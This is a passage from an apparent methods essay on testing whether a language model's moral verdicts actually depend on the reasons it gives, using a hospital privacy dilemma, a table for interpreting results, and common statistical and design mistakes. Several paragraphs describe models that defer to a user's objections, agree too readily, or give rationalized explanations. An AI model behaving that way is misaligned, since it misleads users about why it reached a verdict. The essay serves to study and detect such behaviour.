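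We could tell the two models apart in the original case by having the nurse object that the hospital has repealed the rule but the patient still wants privacy. If the models respond as the four versions suggest, model 1 will keep its verdict and model 2 will drop its "no", even though the only reason it gave for that answer still holds.

### Which results support which conclusion

The next table shows what different results would mean for a model that says no and cites the patient's request. The four words in the left-hand column describe the rate of "do not tell" with both reasons, only the request, only the rule, and neither reason.

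| Result | Conclusion it supports | Does the verdict rest on the request? | Does it depend on the request? | Is the model responsive to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, low, low | The verdict follows the request | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| High, high, low, low, but still high if the patient asks staff to tell his daughter | Any mention of a request triggers "no" | No | Yes | Not to what he wants |
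| High, high, high, low, and the request contributes alongside the rule | Both reasons are at work | Yes | No | Yes |
| High, high, high, low, and the request contributes only without the rule | The request is a backup | No | No | Yes |
| High, low, high, low | The verdict follows the rule | No | No | To the rule |
| High, low, low, low | The model needs both reasons together | In part | Yes | Yes |
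| High, high, high, high | The answer is fixed, or there is a further reason | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| Good and bad objections work equally well | The model defers to the nurse | Not shown | Not shown | No |

The criteria give the most conflicting results for two of these models. The model in which any mention of a request triggers a "no" passes the simple counterfactual test, as the upset colleague did, while the model in which both reasons influence the answer fails it.

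Some of the entries also depend on which theory of basing is right. Swain would say the verdict is based on the request even when the request is only a backup, and on Tolliver's theory even model 2's verdict could be based on it. Someone who accepts either theory will find fewer cases of rationalization in the same data.

The responsiveness column is more lenient than the nurse might want, because model 2 may well count as moderately responsive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, just as the frightened colleague may.

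### Common mistakes

It is easy to change two facts at once. If the researcher had compared the original case with one where the patient made no request and the ward had no rule, model 1 would have dropped from 97 to 11 and model 2 from 97 to 12, and she might have concluded that both were responding to the request. Deleting a single sentence can also change two facts. If the patient asked for privacy "because my daughter is about to sit her exams", deleting his request also deletes a fact about the daughter.

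Writing each version in only one way is also a mistake. A hundred runs of the same prompt show how much the model's answers vary on that prompt, but not how much they would vary if the nurse had put the case differently. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent observations. Suppose the researcher writes ten wordings of a version and runs each ten times, and the model always says no to nine of them and never to the tenth. If she treats these as 100 independent runs, she gets 90% with a margin of about 6 points, but the margin is about 20 points if she treats each wording as one observation. Miller found a similar gap on a real reading test where groups of questions shared a passage. The correct standard error was three times the naive one.

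The different wordings must still describe the same moral situation. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes having this checked independently and setting the rule for classifying verdicts and reasons in advance. If the researcher uses the same wordings for all four versions, she can compare the versions wording by wording, which usually reduces the margin of error.

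People also often mistake a model's agreement for responsiveness to reasons. If the nurse says, "But surely his daughter ought to know," and the model replies that she is right, it has changed its verdict without receiving a new reason. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding one sentence could shift verdicts in a consistent direction. When narrators mentioned that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted, the models blamed them more. A model may also agree too readily with a suggestion about itself, so asking model 2 whether it would have said no without the rule is no substitute for removing the rule.

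One verdict is weak evidence about the whole system. The results for model 1 concern a choice between a patient's request and a daughter's wish to know. The model might still ignore requests from patients with addictions, as one of the colleagues did. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about activation patching, which supports claims only about the kinds of prompt that researchers have tried. If the researcher repeated the whole design on 30 cases, chosen at random from those the model will face, and found no rationalization, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Similarly, model 2's answer to the nurse doesn't show that all its moral explanations are rationalizations.

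The way a model is asked also affects its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 1,200 altered and unaltered dilemmas to their four models in three ways, one of which gave no instructions. A model reached the same verdict on a dilemma all three times in only 35.7% of cases. If a hospital uses model 1 with its own instructions and a tick-box form, the researcher would have to run the tests again with that setup.
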